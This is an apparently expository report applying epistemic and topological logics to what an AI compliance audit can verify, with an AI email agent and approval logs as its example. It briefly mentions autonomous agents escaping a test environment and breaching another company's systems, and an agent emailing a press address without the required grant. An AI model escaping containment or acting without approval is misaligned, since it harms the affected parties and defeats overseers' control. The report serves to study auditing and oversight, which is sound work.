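# Verification effort and auditor knowledge: formal models of what an audit can establish about an AI system's compliance

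## What an auditor examines, and what it means to know that an AI system complies

In a compliance audit, someone other than the company that built or runs an AI system examines whether the system has kept a stated rule. The rule may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the company's own published policy. The auditor gathers evidence about the system and the records around it, compares that evidence with the rule, and reports a conclusion to people who could not examine the system themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterizes what a system or an organization does. For example, an auditor would verify a company's figure for the computing power used in a training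 run, but evaluate how readily its model helps a user write malware. A compliance audit is mostly verification. The auditor checks a compliance claim, which is a precise statement that the system has kept a stated rule and is either true or false of the system or its record.

Several parties have a stake in whether an AI system complies. The developer, or the deployer if that is a different company, holds nearly all the relevant information and has commercial reasons to want a good result. Outsiders therefore discount what a company reports about itself and want an auditor. Brundage and colleagues observe that the auditor has no such conflict of interest but often has too little access to assess the risk. A regulator sets or enforces the rule. Customers, investors, insurers and the public usually see only the published conclusion.

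The law does not always set out what an auditor should examine. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically as they run. This requirement takes effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

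### Effort and access

An auditor's effort and access can each be limited. Effort is the checking the auditor does, measured in queries to the system, records read, time, money or computation. The access level is the kinds of thing the auditor may look at. The lowest level covers only the outputs that any customer sees. Deeper levels add the raw scores from which a model picks its output, the activations (intermediate numerical values) inside the model, or the company's logs, training records and staff.

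A recent inquiry was limited in both time and access. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers worked from seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. A longer investigation would not have lifted the restriction on queries, or vice versa. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the published report, so the public had less access than the investigators.

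In their experiments, Goyal and colleagues further divide effort into data (how many queries the auditor may make) and compute (how large a neural network the auditor may train to carry out the audit), and vary both along with access. Brundage and colleagues also list access to non-public information separately from time and talent as inputs to a more demanding audit. Effort and access together make up the audit depth, which is how much and what kind of checking the auditor did. The two tend to increase together, since a company that opens its internal documents to an auditor usually does so for a longer engagement, but their definitions are independent.

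An audit's quality depends on more than its depth. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, also ask who controls the auditor and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. Even an auditor with full access to a company's internals may be reading files that the company could have rewritten.

### Knowledge as truth in every open state

We still need to say when an auditor who has looked at something knows that the claim is true. The standard formal answer comes from epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, and goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. In a later formulation, which *Notes to Epistemic Logic* (Rendsvig, Symons and Wang, 2023) reproduces, Hintikka described knowledge as a division of all possible scenarios into those compatible with what a person knows and those incompatible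 with it. He thought that most of epistemic logic needed nothing more.

Applied to an audit, the definition has three ingredients. A possible state is one complete way the audited system and its record could be, given what the auditor knows so far. Call the set of all possible states S. The evidence is the subset E of S that the auditor's observations leave open; the smaller E is, the stronger the evidence. A claim corresponds to the set C of states in which it is true. Then:

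K(C) holds exactly when E ⊆ C.

The auditor knows the claim when it is true in every state that the evidence leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the same condition in another form, that the person's information rules out every case in which the claim is false. If the observations are truthful, the actual state is in E, so whatever the auditor knows is true.

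Take a single email that an AI agent sent to an outside address, under a rule that a person must approve each such email before it leaves. Three states are possible:

- A: a person approved the email before it left.
- L: a person approved it, but only after it left.
- N: nobody approved it.

The firm complied only in state A. At the start E = {A, L, N}, so the auditor knows neither whether a person approved the email nor whether the firm complied. The auditor then finds a genuine approval on file, without a time, which removes N and leaves E = {A, L}. The auditor now knows that a person approved the email at some point, because this is true in both remaining states, but does not know that the firm complied, because in L it did not. If the auditor next finds that the approval came before the delivery, E shrinks to {A} and the auditor knows that the firm complied. If the approval came after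 the delivery, E shrinks to {L} and the auditor knows that the firm did not comply.

Removing states can only add to what the auditor knows about the email, because a claim that was true in every state of the larger set is true in every state of the smaller one. (Claims about the auditor's own ignorance are an exception, since an observation can make them false.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016), which surveys the logics of how information changes knowledge, defines the basic step as a truthful announcement that deletes every state in which its content is false. The entry notes that this assumes the information is true and that everyone accepts it without question. An auditor often cannot assume this. If someone at the firm could have forged the approval, finding it on file does not remove N, because a forged approval could be on file in N too. The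 observation then leaves open every state in which the auditor would have found the same file.

An observer's access determines which states they can tell apart, however long they observe. The *Epistemic Logic* entry gives the example of Zoe, who wants to know what is in a yard that she can hear but not see. There may or may not be a hen, which always clucks, and there may or may not be a dog, which never barks, so there are four possible states. Hearing the hen leaves two, hen with dog and hen without dog, and listening for longer doesn't rule out either. To learn about the dog, she needs a different kind of observation, looking over the fence.

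### What the standard definition leaves out

The definition leaves out the time it takes to gather evidence. *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a database query, a security check or a robot's survey of a building uses time, memory, energy or money, while standard epistemic logics usually treat getting evidence as if it used no resources. The standard model can represent an auditor who has read ten records and one who has read ten thousand as two different sets E. It doesn't represent the resources needed to get from one to the other, or whether the auditor had them.

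The definition also ignores the effort of reasoning: an auditor counts as knowing every logical consequence of the evidence at once. An auditor who has copied two logs to a laptop but not yet compared them already counts as knowing every mismatch between them. *Epistemic modal logic*, an entry in the collaborative reference wiki nLab, quotes a view that accepts this, saying that standard logics capture "not actual knowledge, but potential knowledge — what one is entitled to know." That reading is useful for an audit, but it doesn't specify how much work the auditor must do to turn potential knowledge into an actual finding.

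The set S is also an idealization, though a less noticed one. The *Epistemic Logic* entry notes that the standard approach fixes all the propositions of interest at the start and does not cover new ones that turn up later. If an auditor has never considered that the agent might send mail by a second route, S has no state for that possibility. So no evidence can rule that route out, and the auditor may satisfy the definition of knowledge and still be wrong.

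The closest formal precedent for this treatment of inspection comes from systems engineering. *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (Kannan and Salado, 2025) treats testing engineered systems as a way of building knowledge and defines it in dynamic epistemic logic. Its starting axioms are that an agent can collect information about a system and about how that system operates with others, and that information shapes confidence. The axioms don't cover the effort of collecting information, and the paper is not about AI audits. No published work appears to apply logics in which observation uses resources to AI audits, so examples that apply them to an AI agent and its emails are illustrations, not results that the logicians claim.

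### A firm, an agent and 10,000 emails

The running example adapts a teaching case by Zhao, who fixes a claim, its scope and its records before any checking starts. In Zhao's case, a firm runs an AI agent that summarizes documents and emails them, and the firm states that a person approves every external email. This report adds that the agent sent 10,000 external emails in one quarter. The compliance claim is that, for each of these emails, a signed-in person approved a permission covering it before it was sent. One permission may cover a batch. Three kinds of record are relevant to the claim.

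| Record | Who or what writes it | What an entry shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat confirmation | The agent's own interface | Someone using a named account confirmed something in the chat | Whether that person authorized this recipient and this content |
| Grant | The authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions | A signed-in person approved a permission, with its scope and time | Whether an email followed, and what the person understood |
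| Delivery log | The mail gateway, which every external email must pass | An email left, with its recipient and time | Whether anyone approved it |

In Zhao's central episode, the agent emails a document to a press address on 6 March 2026. The chat interface has a confirmation recorded under a user's account, and the gateway logs the delivery, but the authorization server has no grant that covers the email. The firm's rule requires a grant, so the firm broke its rule regardless of what the user meant by the click. An auditor who read only the chat confirmations would have judged the email compliant.

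Suppose the delivery log and the grant log are both complete and truthful for the quarter. Each of the 10,000 emails either has a covering grant or lacks one, which gives 2^10,000 possible states, and the claim is true in only one of them. To check an email, the auditor matches its delivery entry to a grant. Each successful match halves the number of states that remain possible. After 9,999 matches, two states remain, and in one of them the last email was sent without approval, so the auditor still does not know that the claim is true. The 10,000th match rules out that state, and the auditor then knows that the claim is true for the quarter.

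Refuting the claim can take less checking than establishing it. An auditor who finds one email without a covering grant can stop reading, because that email rules out the only state in which the claim is true. Zhao proves more generally that if a policy requires a grant for every action, a record of one action and a complete grant log with no grant for it contradict the claim, whatever other records are missing. The auditor may find such an email on the first check or the last. If 100 of the 10,000 emails lack approval, the auditor needs 9,901 checks to be certain of finding one. An auditor reading in random order would usually find one far sooner, but the possible-states definition doesn't account for probability.

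The audit depends heavily on the assumption that the logs are complete. In another of Zhao's episodes, the authorization server has lost an hour of its log in a storage migration, and an email from that hour has no grant in any surviving record. The grant may never have existed, or the server may have issued it and lost the entry, so the right finding is that the email's compliance cannot be determined from the records. A genuine record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a provider that monitored 3,413 public addresses and had to exclude 82 because its readings might have been partial; 74 of those had stopped at exactly the reading software's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A digital fingerprint of a page cut off in this way is authentic, but it is evidence only about the part before the cut. If the auditor of the email agent had taken the count of 10,000 from the agent's own log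 instead of the gateway's, the auditor could never have ruled out a 10,001st email that the agent had not logged.

The firm's sentence "A person approves every external email" has no end date, so it can also mean every email the agent will ever send. The 10,000 matches don't rule out a state in which an email goes out next week without approval, and ten million matches wouldn't either. The auditor could turn to other evidence, such as a gateway configured to block any email without a grant, but the conclusion would then depend on the configuration staying in place. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and the software around them.

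Most audits read far less than the full record. Suppose the auditor has time for 500 of the quarter's 10,000 emails and finds a valid grant for each. By the strict definition, the auditor knows that those 500 complied but not that the whole quarter did, since 2^9,500 states remain possible and the claim is false in all but one of them. This is correct, but it doesn't treat the 500 approvals as evidence about the other emails. A statistician would put a limit on how many unapproved emails the remaining 9,500 could plausibly contain. A logician concerned with effort would add that the claim, if true, can be established by further reading, and might state how much reading that would take. Each of these answers lets the auditor report something different after the same amount of checking.

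## Knowledge as something that further inspection could reach

Further checks could confirm that all of the quarter's emails complied, but never that all future emails will. The standard definition of knowledge treats the two claims alike when the auditor knows neither. In 1992 the logicians Lawrence Moss and Rohit Parikh proposed a logic that can express the difference. It keeps the operator K for what the current evidence establishes and adds an operator for effort, which covers any further observation, measurement or computation that would make the evidence more precise.

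Looking harder at a log does not change what happened, and Georgatos (1995) points out in *Knowledge on Treelike Spaces* that the effort operator makes no difference to a sentence unless the sentence also contains K. K on its own describes what an observer knows at one moment. A language with both operators can state that a claim, if true, is one that somebody could come to know. This holds for a claim about the quarter's emails but not for one about all future emails. Adding the effort operator does not change the definition of K, so anyone who accepts the standard account of knowledge can accept this one without giving anything up.

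### States, evidence and effort

Georgatos (1993), in *Modal Logics of Topological Spaces*, sets out Moss and Parikh's definitions. The definitions start from a set S of possible states, as the standard account does, and add a collection O of subsets of S. Each member of O is a body of evidence that the observer could come to hold. S itself is a member of O because an observer may begin with no evidence. The pair (S, O) is called a subset space. In an audit, the access level determines O. A set of states belongs to O only if some check available to the auditor would leave exactly those states possible.

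A sentence is true or false at a pair (x, E). Here x is the actual state and E is the current evidence, a member of O that contains x. The words "not" and "and" work as usual, and three further rules do the rest:

- A basic claim, one that mentions neither knowledge nor effort, is true at (x, E) when it is true in the state x. The evidence makes no difference.
- Kφ is true at (x, E) when φ is true at (y, E) for every state y in E.
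- ◇φ is true at (x, E) when O contains some F such that x ∈ F ⊆ E and φ is true at (x, F).

Under the last rule, which defines effort, ◇φ means that φ holds after some further truthful observation. The observation must be truthful because F must still contain x, so no amount of effort rules out the actual state. ◇Kφ means that further inspection could bring the observer to know φ. This formula may be true even if nobody carries out that inspection. Georgatos stresses that observers do not know in advance which information will reach them, or whether any will.

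### The axioms

Two laws concern effort alone. The law φ → ◇φ means that making no new observation counts as a trivial case of effort, and ◇◇φ → ◇φ means that two rounds of inspection count as one longer round. K obeys its standard laws, so whatever an observer knows is true, and observers always know whether they know something.

Under the persistence axiom, if A is a basic claim, then ◇A → A and ◇¬A → ¬A. Observation therefore never changes the facts observed, so reading the grant log does not make an email approved. The axiom does not extend to claims about knowledge, since "the auditor does not know whether email 7 was approved" is true before the auditor reads the entry and false afterwards. The axiom also assumes that the system does not behave differently because someone is inspecting it.

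The cross axiom links effort with K. If an observer knows that φ would hold after any further observation, then after any further observation the observer will know φ. If we write Lφ for "the evidence leaves φ open" (short for ¬K¬φ), the axiom becomes ◇Lφ → L◇φ. To prove this, suppose some further evidence F would leave open a state y in which φ holds. F lies inside the current evidence E, so y is already open now, and an observer in y could obtain F too. The current evidence therefore leaves open a state from which effort could make φ true.

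The converse fails. Before reading email 7, the auditor cannot rule out that reading it would reveal a missing approval. But if a person did approve the email, no truthful observation could lead the auditor to know that the approval is missing.

Together the two axioms imply that checking never destroys knowledge of a basic fact. An auditor who knows a basic fact A also knows, by persistence, that A will hold after any further observation. By the cross axiom, the auditor will then still know A after that observation. Moss and Parikh proved the system sound and complete, meaning that its axioms and rules derive exactly the sentences that are true at every pair in every subset space.

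In their system O can be any collection of sets that includes S. Georgatos argued that this is too permissive. If an observer could obtain F, and could instead obtain G, the observer should be able to obtain both and hold their intersection. There should likewise be an earlier, weaker position from which either was still available, and that position is their union. He therefore added an axiom for each operation:

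- For intersections: if some observation would settle φ for good, then no other observation can put φ out of reach.
- For unions: suppose effort could bring the observer to know φ from the actual state, and could also do so from some other state that the evidence leaves open. Then a single body of evidence covers both states, and φ stays within reach throughout it.

The first assumption is reasonable for reading logs, since reading one entry does not prevent reading another. It fails where one check makes another impossible. Kannan and Salado give the example of scheduling a test that requires an intact system after one that destroys the system.

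The intended models are topological spaces, in which the members of O are the open sets. O contains the empty set and S, the intersection of any two of its members, and the union of any number of them, even infinitely many. Georgatos's enlarged system is sound and complete for these spaces. In *Knowledge Theoretic Properties of Topological Spaces*, Georgatos also proves that the theory is decidable, so a program could in principle determine whether any given sentence about knowledge and effort holds in all topological spaces.

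### Verifiable and refutable claims

An auditor would use the logic mainly to sort claims. A claim A is verifiable when A → ◇KA holds at every pair, which means that whenever A is true, some further observation would bring the observer to know it. Moss and Parikh observed that in a topological space, the verifiable claims are exactly those for which the states that make them true form an open set.

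The proof takes two steps. If A is verifiable, every state in which A is true belongs to some open set inside A, so A is the union of those sets and is therefore open. Conversely, if A is open and true in x, an observer with evidence E can move to the intersection of E and A, which is open, contains x and includes only states in which A is true. The observer then knows A.

A claim A is refutable when ¬A → ◇K¬A holds at every pair, so that whenever A is false, some observation would reveal this. The states where a refutable claim is true form a closed set, so the states outside it form an open set. In *Knowability as continuity*, Baltag and van Benthem (2024) explain the distinction in terms of experiments. Whenever an open property holds, some experiment can show that it does, while a closed property is one that experiments can falsify.

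Georgatos uses a compliance check as an example. A police officer measures the speed of passing cars with a device accurate to within 1 km/h, on a road with a limit of 80 km/h. A car travels at 79.5 and the device shows 79.2. The officer knows only that the speed is between 78.2 and 80.2, not whether the car is speeding. A second reading or a better device could settle it. But if the car travels at exactly 80, no reading will settle it, because each one leaves open a range with speeds both above and below the limit.

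Whether compliance with a limit can be verified or refuted therefore depends on how the limit is worded. "The speed is at most 80" is refutable but not verifiable, because a car at exactly 80 complies but no measurement can establish that. "The speed is below 80" is verifiable but not refutable. A cap on the computing power used in a training run would raise the same problem if auditors could only estimate the figure to within a margin.

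### An endless stream of emails

Georgatos's other example is a machine that prints binary digits one after another. An observer who has seen 111 cannot tell whether the machine will print 1 forever or print a 0 later. The email agent has the same structure if it never stops sending. If 0 stands for an approved email and 1 for an unapproved one, a state is an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, which the auditor reads in order from the start. After n emails, the evidence is the set of all sequences that begin with the n digits read so far.

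Any two of these sets either share no elements or one contains the other. Georgatos calls such structures treelike spaces and gives them their own complete and decidable set of axioms. All unions of these sets, together with the empty set, form a topology, although the sets alone do not. A claim about the stream is verifiable exactly when it is open in that topology.

| Claim about the stream | Verifiable | Refutable |
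|---|---|---|
| Some email, at some time, is unapproved | Yes | No |
| No email is ever unapproved | No | Yes |
| None of the first 10,000 emails is unapproved | Yes | Yes |
| Only finitely many emails are unapproved | No | No |

If the first claim is true, the stream has a first 1 at some position n, and the auditor knows the claim after n readings. If it is false, the stream is all 0s. However many 0s the auditor has read, they are consistent with a 1 appearing later, so the auditor never knows that the claim is false.

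The second claim, which is the firm's, is the negation of the first. It is true only in the state where the stream is all 0s, and no finite reading rules out every other state. Reading the stream can therefore show that the claim is false, but no auditor who relies on it, however skilled, will ever know that the claim is true, even if the agent obtains approval for every email it ever sends.

A cut-off date turns the claim into one that an auditor can settle whatever the agent did. For example, the auditor can read the first 10,000 digits to find out whether any of the first 10,000 emails was unapproved.

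The fourth claim, which a firm might make after a failure, is that the fault is fixed and every email from some point on has approval. An auditor can neither confirm nor refute this, because any finite run of digits could continue with 0s forever or with 1s recurring forever. Georgatos proves a similar result, that no observer of a digit stream will ever know that a digit appears infinitely often. The claim becomes refutable if the firm names the starting point, for example by saying that every email after number 20,000 has approval, and also verifiable if the firm names an end point as well.

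This pattern follows from how claims combine. Joining verifiable claims with "or" produces a verifiable claim, even when there are infinitely many of them, and joining refutable claims with "and" likewise produces a refutable claim. "Email 1 was approved" is both verifiable and refutable, as is the same claim about any other single email. A promise about every future email joins all of these claims with "and", so it is refutable. It is not verifiable, because an auditor can check only finitely many emails.

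All of this depends on O, and so on what the auditor may look at. If the authorization server has lost its record for email 7, no set in O separates the streams in which a person approved that email from those in which nobody did. The claim about the first 10,000 emails is then no longer verifiable, and it isn't refutable either, because email 7 might be the only violation. New kinds of evidence can also make a claim verifiable. Proof that the gateway's block on emails without a grant is permanent would do this for the claim about all future emails.

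### Announcements and engineering tests

An auditor also learns from what other people report. The public announcements described earlier delete states from the whole model, whereas effort in a subset space shrinks only the observer's current evidence. *Announcement as effort on topological spaces* (van Ditmarsch, Knight and Özgün, 2016) redefines announcement to work the same way as effort.

Their definition of an announcement uses the interior of a claim φ, the largest open set inside the set of states where φ is true. The interior consists of the states in which some observation could establish φ. People can announce φ only in one of these states, and the announcement narrows the listeners' evidence to the part that lies within the interior. An announcement therefore conveys both that φ was true and that evidence for φ was available.

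They illustrate this with two archaeologists, Indiana Jones and Emile Belloq, who are looking for a jewel in a tomb. The tomb may or may not contain the jewel, may or may not be in the Valley of Tombs, and may or may not have been discovered. Nobody can learn anything about the jewel or the location until someone discovers the tomb, so the four states with an undiscovered tomb form an open set whose only smaller open subset is the empty set. In those states, neither man can learn from an announcement whether there is a jewel. If someone announces that there is one, both men also learn that someone has discovered the tomb.

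In the email agent example, the firm can announce to an auditor, under this definition, that email 412 had a grant, and a truthful announcement has the same effect as reading the entry. The firm cannot announce, in this sense, that no email will ever be unapproved, because that claim is true only of the stream of 0s. Every non-empty open set contains other streams, so the claim's interior is empty. The firm can still publish the claim, but doing so provides no evidence of the kind the model recognizes.

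Whether effort and announcement are fully equivalent was still an open question in 2016. The operator for "after some announcement" ranges over what can be expressed in the logic's language, while the effort operator ranges over every open set. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues suggest that some models may contain open sets that no sentence describes, and propose looking for a model of this kind in which the two operators differ.

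Kannan and Salado are more cautious about what an observer learns from an engineering test. They define a verification activity as an event after which the engineer knows the verification evidence, which is the data the activity produced. The engineer knows only the data, and this knowledge leads to a belief that the system does or does not meet the verification criterion. On this account, an auditor who finds a grant on file would know that the file contains the entry and believe that a person approved the email. A subset space has no operator for belief, and represents the same doubt by not ruling out the states in which the entry is forged.

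Kannan and Salado also note that engineers could generally make infinitely many observations of a system against one requirement, so a criterion has to specify which observations count, such as the number of points at which to measure an optical instrument's performance. In the terms used here, the criterion substitutes a claim that a finite test can settle for a requirement that testing might only be able to refute. The engineer then has to judge whether meeting the criterion is good enough reason to believe that the system meets the requirement.

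### What is known and what is knowable

*Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (Bjorndahl and Özgün, 2016) distinguishes "evidence-in-hand", which someone already holds, from "evidence-out-there", which exists whether or not anyone has collected it. A person who has measured their height as 5 feet 10 inches, give or take an inch, has evidence in hand that they are under 6 feet. A claim is knowable when some true piece of evidence entails it, even if nobody has collected that evidence.

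Bjorndahl and Özgün use the distinction between evidence in hand and evidence out there to clarify two principles about belief proposed by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. The first is that people believe whatever they know, and the second is that people who are certain of something are also certain that they know it. They argue that the first is plausible for evidence in hand and the second only for evidence out there. The second then becomes a rule of responsible belief, that people should be certain of something only if they think they could come to know it. By that rule, an auditor could responsibly become certain about the quarter's emails before reading all of them, but no one could responsibly be certain that the agent will never send an unapproved email if reading the stream is the only way to find out.

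The distinction also limits what an auditor may report halfway through. Suppose the firm did comply that quarter and the auditor has read 500 emails. Further reading would then establish compliance, but the auditor does not yet know that it would. Only truths can be known, so inspection could establish compliance only if the firm complied. An auditor who knew that inspection could establish compliance would therefore already know that the firm complied. After 500 emails, the auditor knows only that further reading would show whether the firm complied. An auditor who writes "We expect the remaining checks to confirm compliance" goes beyond that and needs other support, such as statistics.

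### Fitch's argument and an auditor's blind spots

Verifiability so far has applied only to basic claims. The reason is an argument that the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963. Take any truth p that nobody knows, and read K as "somebody knows". The sentence "p, and not Kp" is then true, but nobody can know it:

1. Suppose somebody knows that p is true and that nobody knows p.
2. Whoever knows a conjunction knows each part, so this person knows p. Hence Kp.
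3. This person also knows the second part, and whatever anyone knows is true. Hence not Kp.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the supposition is false.

If every truth were knowable, "p, and not Kp" could therefore never be true, and so every truth would already be known to somebody. Since that is absurd, some truths are unknowable. But p itself may still be knowable. If p is "email 7 was unapproved", an auditor can learn p by reading the log, and "nobody knows p" then becomes false.

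By contrast, Bjorndahl and Özgün's knowability operator can hold of "p, and not Kp", because their definition requires evidence that the sentence was true before anyone gathered that evidence. They suggest reading the operator applied to φ as "one could come to know what φ used to express".

For an auditor, the argument rules out one kind of entry in an audit report. No auditor can correctly report "email 7 was unapproved, and we do not know that it was". Several neighbouring statements are possible:

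- The auditor can know that it doesn't know whether email 7 was approved, and can list email 7 as unchecked.
- After reading the entry, the auditor can report in the past tense that email 7 was unapproved and that until then it had not known.
- A second auditor can know that email 7 was unapproved and that the first auditor does not know it.
- The auditor can know that it has missed violations without knowing which ones. If each grant covers exactly one email and the server's counter shows 9,997 grants for 10,000 emails, then three emails lack a grant, and the auditor knows this before identifying any of them.

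An auditor can report how much it has not examined, and sometimes how many violations it has yet to find, but it cannot report the content of any particular violation it does not know about.

Assa (2026), in *The Epistemic Risk of Risk*, works out what this means for institutions that manage financial, flood and modelling risks. In that paper, Kp means that the institution has endorsed the risk claim p firmly enough for certification, audit reliance or a board's signature. Assa considers two principles that sound like good practice. The first is that if p is a real risk, then failing to recognize p is also a risk for the institution. The second is that the institution should be able to recognize every real risk.

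Together, the two principles repeat Fitch's argument. The first puts "p, and not Kp" on the list of risks, and the second requires that the institution be able to recognize it, which is impossible. Unless the framework tolerates overlap between a claim and its negation, it follows that the institution has already recognized every real risk. Assa takes this as a sign that a framework built on both principles cannot allow for real but unrecognized risks, not as a description of any institution.

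Assa proposes recording claims about the world, such as "the model underestimates large losses", in one register. A separate audit layer records claims about the institution's own knowledge, such as which risks it has not validated or passed on. This removes the contradiction and matches the usual practice of having someone else review an auditor's work. But the people who run the audit layer also have blind spots, and Fitch's argument applies to those too. Adding a reviewer therefore changes which truths go unrecognized but cannot guarantee that all are recognized.

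### Effort without a size

This logic does not measure the amount of effort, which is a problem for an auditor with a budget. ◇KA is true whether it would take one more record to settle A or ten billion. The claims "none of the first 10,000 emails is unapproved" and "none of the first trillion emails is unapproved" fall into the same class, although only the first is within an ordinary auditor's reach. The problem is worse for claims that are verifiable but not refutable, such as "some email is unapproved". Even if that claim is true, the first unapproved email may be the third or the trillionth, and the logic does not tell the auditor how many emails to check before stopping.

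The objection is correct, but it is still useful to sort claims by kind before considering cost. If inspection cannot verify a claim at all, a larger budget will not help, and the firm has to reword the claim or offer a different sort of evidence. It is better to learn this before paying for the audit.

If a claim about the email stream is both verifiable and refutable, then there is a fixed number N such that reading the first N emails settles the claim, whatever the agent does. To see why, call a finite run of digits unsettled if it leaves both answers open, and suppose that there were unsettled runs of every length. Every beginning of an unsettled run is also unsettled, so these runs form an infinite tree with at most two branches at each point. Such a tree must contain an endless path, which would be a stream on which no amount of reading settles the claim. This contradicts the assumption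 that the claim is both verifiable and refutable. The argument requires each email to have only finitely many possible outcomes, and it does not give the size of N.

Baltag and van Benthem make a similar distinction for measurements. If one quantity depends continuously on another, an observer can find the first to any desired precision by measuring the second precisely enough. The observer may not know beforehand how precise is enough, because this can vary with the actual state. If the dependence is uniformly continuous, the same measurement precision is enough in every state, so the observer can choose the instrument in advance.

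Effort can also be restricted, as Georgatos suggests, to algorithms whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. A verifiable claim is then one that such an algorithm could confirm when the claim is true, and he identifies these claims with the complexity class NP. This restriction limits how quickly the work can grow as the records get longer, but it does not specify how much work any particular check takes. For that, the logic must state how much effort each piece of evidence requires, as in Majer and colleagues' *Knowledge on a Budget*.

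## Knowledge at a stated price

Evidence that is easy to obtain is often less reliable than evidence that takes more effort. A developer can tell an auditor within a day that an email had approval, while the gateway's log may take a week to arrive and may contradict that claim. The logic of effort cannot represent this conflict, because every observation in a subset space is true. Majer and colleagues attach their prices to a different theory, topological evidence logic, in which evidence can be false.

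*Evidence in Epistemic Logic* (Özgün, 2017) describes the two theories as separate branches of work on topology and knowledge. One began with Moss and Parikh's logic of effort. The other grew out of results from the 1940s by J. C. C. McKinsey and Alfred Tarski, who interpreted the basic operator of modal logic as the interior of a set. Both branches represent evidence by open sets.

### Support that no evidence contradicts

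Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, in *Justified Belief, Knowledge, and the Topology of Evidence*, start from a family of basic pieces of evidence. Each piece is a non-empty set of states, and it may come from a measurement, a computation, someone's testimony or a default assumption. A piece of evidence may leave out the actual state, and two pieces may contradict each other. Three further notions build on these pieces:

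- Combined evidence is any non-empty intersection of finitely many basic pieces.
- An argument for a claim is a union of pieces of combined evidence, each of which lies inside the claim. The arguments, together with the empty set, are the open sets of a topology.
- A justification for a claim is an argument for it that has at least one state in common with every piece of combined evidence. In topology, such a set is dense.

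An agent believes a claim if it has a justification for it. It knows the claim if it has a justification that contains the actual state:

K(C) holds at x exactly when some dense open set U satisfies x ∈ U ⊆ C.

This definition of knowledge is weaker than the one used so far, which required the claim to be true in every state left open. Baltag and colleagues keep the stricter notion, calling it "infallible knowledge", but argue that people know very little in that sense. From here on, an auditor "knows" a claim in the weaker sense unless the text says otherwise.

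In the single-email example, a person approved the email in time (A), approved it late (L) or never approved it (N). The auditor has a genuine grant of approval with no time on it, which is the evidence {A, L}. A manager has also assured the auditor that staff never approve emails late, which is the evidence {A, N}. The intersection of the two is {A}. Every non-empty open set now contains A, so all of them are dense, and the auditor believes that the firm complied.

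If the approval was late, the belief is false because the manager was wrong. But the auditor still knows that a person approved the email, since {A, L} is dense and contains L.

This theory revises an earlier one from *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* (van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit, 2013), which developed a logic for agents whose sources may contradict each other. In the models behind that work, an agent believes whatever every strongest consistent body of evidence supports. This gives the same beliefs as the newer definition when there are finitely many basic pieces of evidence, but it can lead the agent to believe contradictions when there are infinitely many. For example, an auditor might be certain that some email in an endless stream lacks approval and have, for every n, evidence that the first n emails are approved. Any finite number of these pieces are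 consistent with each other, but no state satisfies all of them. Under the earlier definition, the auditor believes everything, including contradictions. Under the newer one, the auditor believes, for each n, that the first unapproved email comes after email n, and never believes a contradiction.

### Resources and what they buy

Majer and colleagues add resources to topological evidence logic by recording, for each open set, which resources would be enough to obtain it. The resources form a semiring, which is a set with two operations: choice ("a or b", written a ⊕ b) and combination ("a together with b", written ab). The element 1 means using no resources, and 0 is the strongest resource, usually one that nobody has.

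When the resource is money, "a or b" is the smaller amount and "a together with b" is the sum. When the resource is waiting time and the auditor requests all the records at once, "a together with b" is the longer of the two waits. A resource can also be something other than a number, such as a pair of time and money, a security clearance, or the roles and groups that may look at a system.

A semiring-annotated topological space, or seat, consists of a set X of states, a topology on X and an annotation. For each open set U and state x, the annotation gives a set A(U, x) of resources, each of which is enough to obtain the evidence U when x is the actual state. It must meet five conditions:

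1. If a is enough for U, then so is a together with any other resource.
2. If a is enough for U, and U lies inside V, then a is enough for V.
3. If a is enough for U and b is enough for U, then "a or b" is enough for U.
4. If a is enough for U and b is enough for V, then a together with b is enough for U ∩ V.
5. The strongest resource is enough for X, the evidence that rules nothing out.

Under the second condition, an auditor who can prove that a person approved email 7 can also prove that a person approved email 7 or email 8. The fifth condition is deliberately weak. Trivial evidence takes no effort to obtain in most of Majer and colleagues' examples, but they note that a logical truth can require a long mathematical proof.

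Prices may depend on the actual state. In one example, a robot explores an unknown graph, and the battery charge it needs to learn something depends on where it starts. A seat is uniform if its prices are the same in every state.

### What a budget can verify

Two operators describe what an auditor can do with a resource a. For a claim P:

- For_a(P) is the set of states in which a is enough to obtain some evidence U ⊆ P.
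- Int_a(P) is the set of states in which a is enough to obtain some evidence U ⊆ P that contains the actual state.

In any state in For_a(P), the budget is enough to obtain support for P, though that support may be false. In states in Int_a(P), the budget is enough to obtain truthful support, so Int_a is the interior operator with a budget limit.

The ordinary interior has four standard properties, and only one of them is sure to survive pricing: Int_a(P) always lies inside P. Majer and colleagues show with a single example that the other three can fail. There are three states, x, y and z, and the open sets are ∅, {x}, {x, y}, {x, z} and X. Costs add up. In state x, the sets {x, y}, {x, z} and X cost 42 each. Everything else costs 43. With a budget of 42:

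- In y and z, the auditor cannot afford even the trivial evidence X. So Int_42(X) is {x}, although the ordinary interior of X is X.
- In x, the auditor can verify {x, y} and can verify {x, z}, but cannot verify that both hold, because {x} costs 43.
- In x, the auditor can verify X for 42, but cannot verify for 42 that it is in a state where this is possible.

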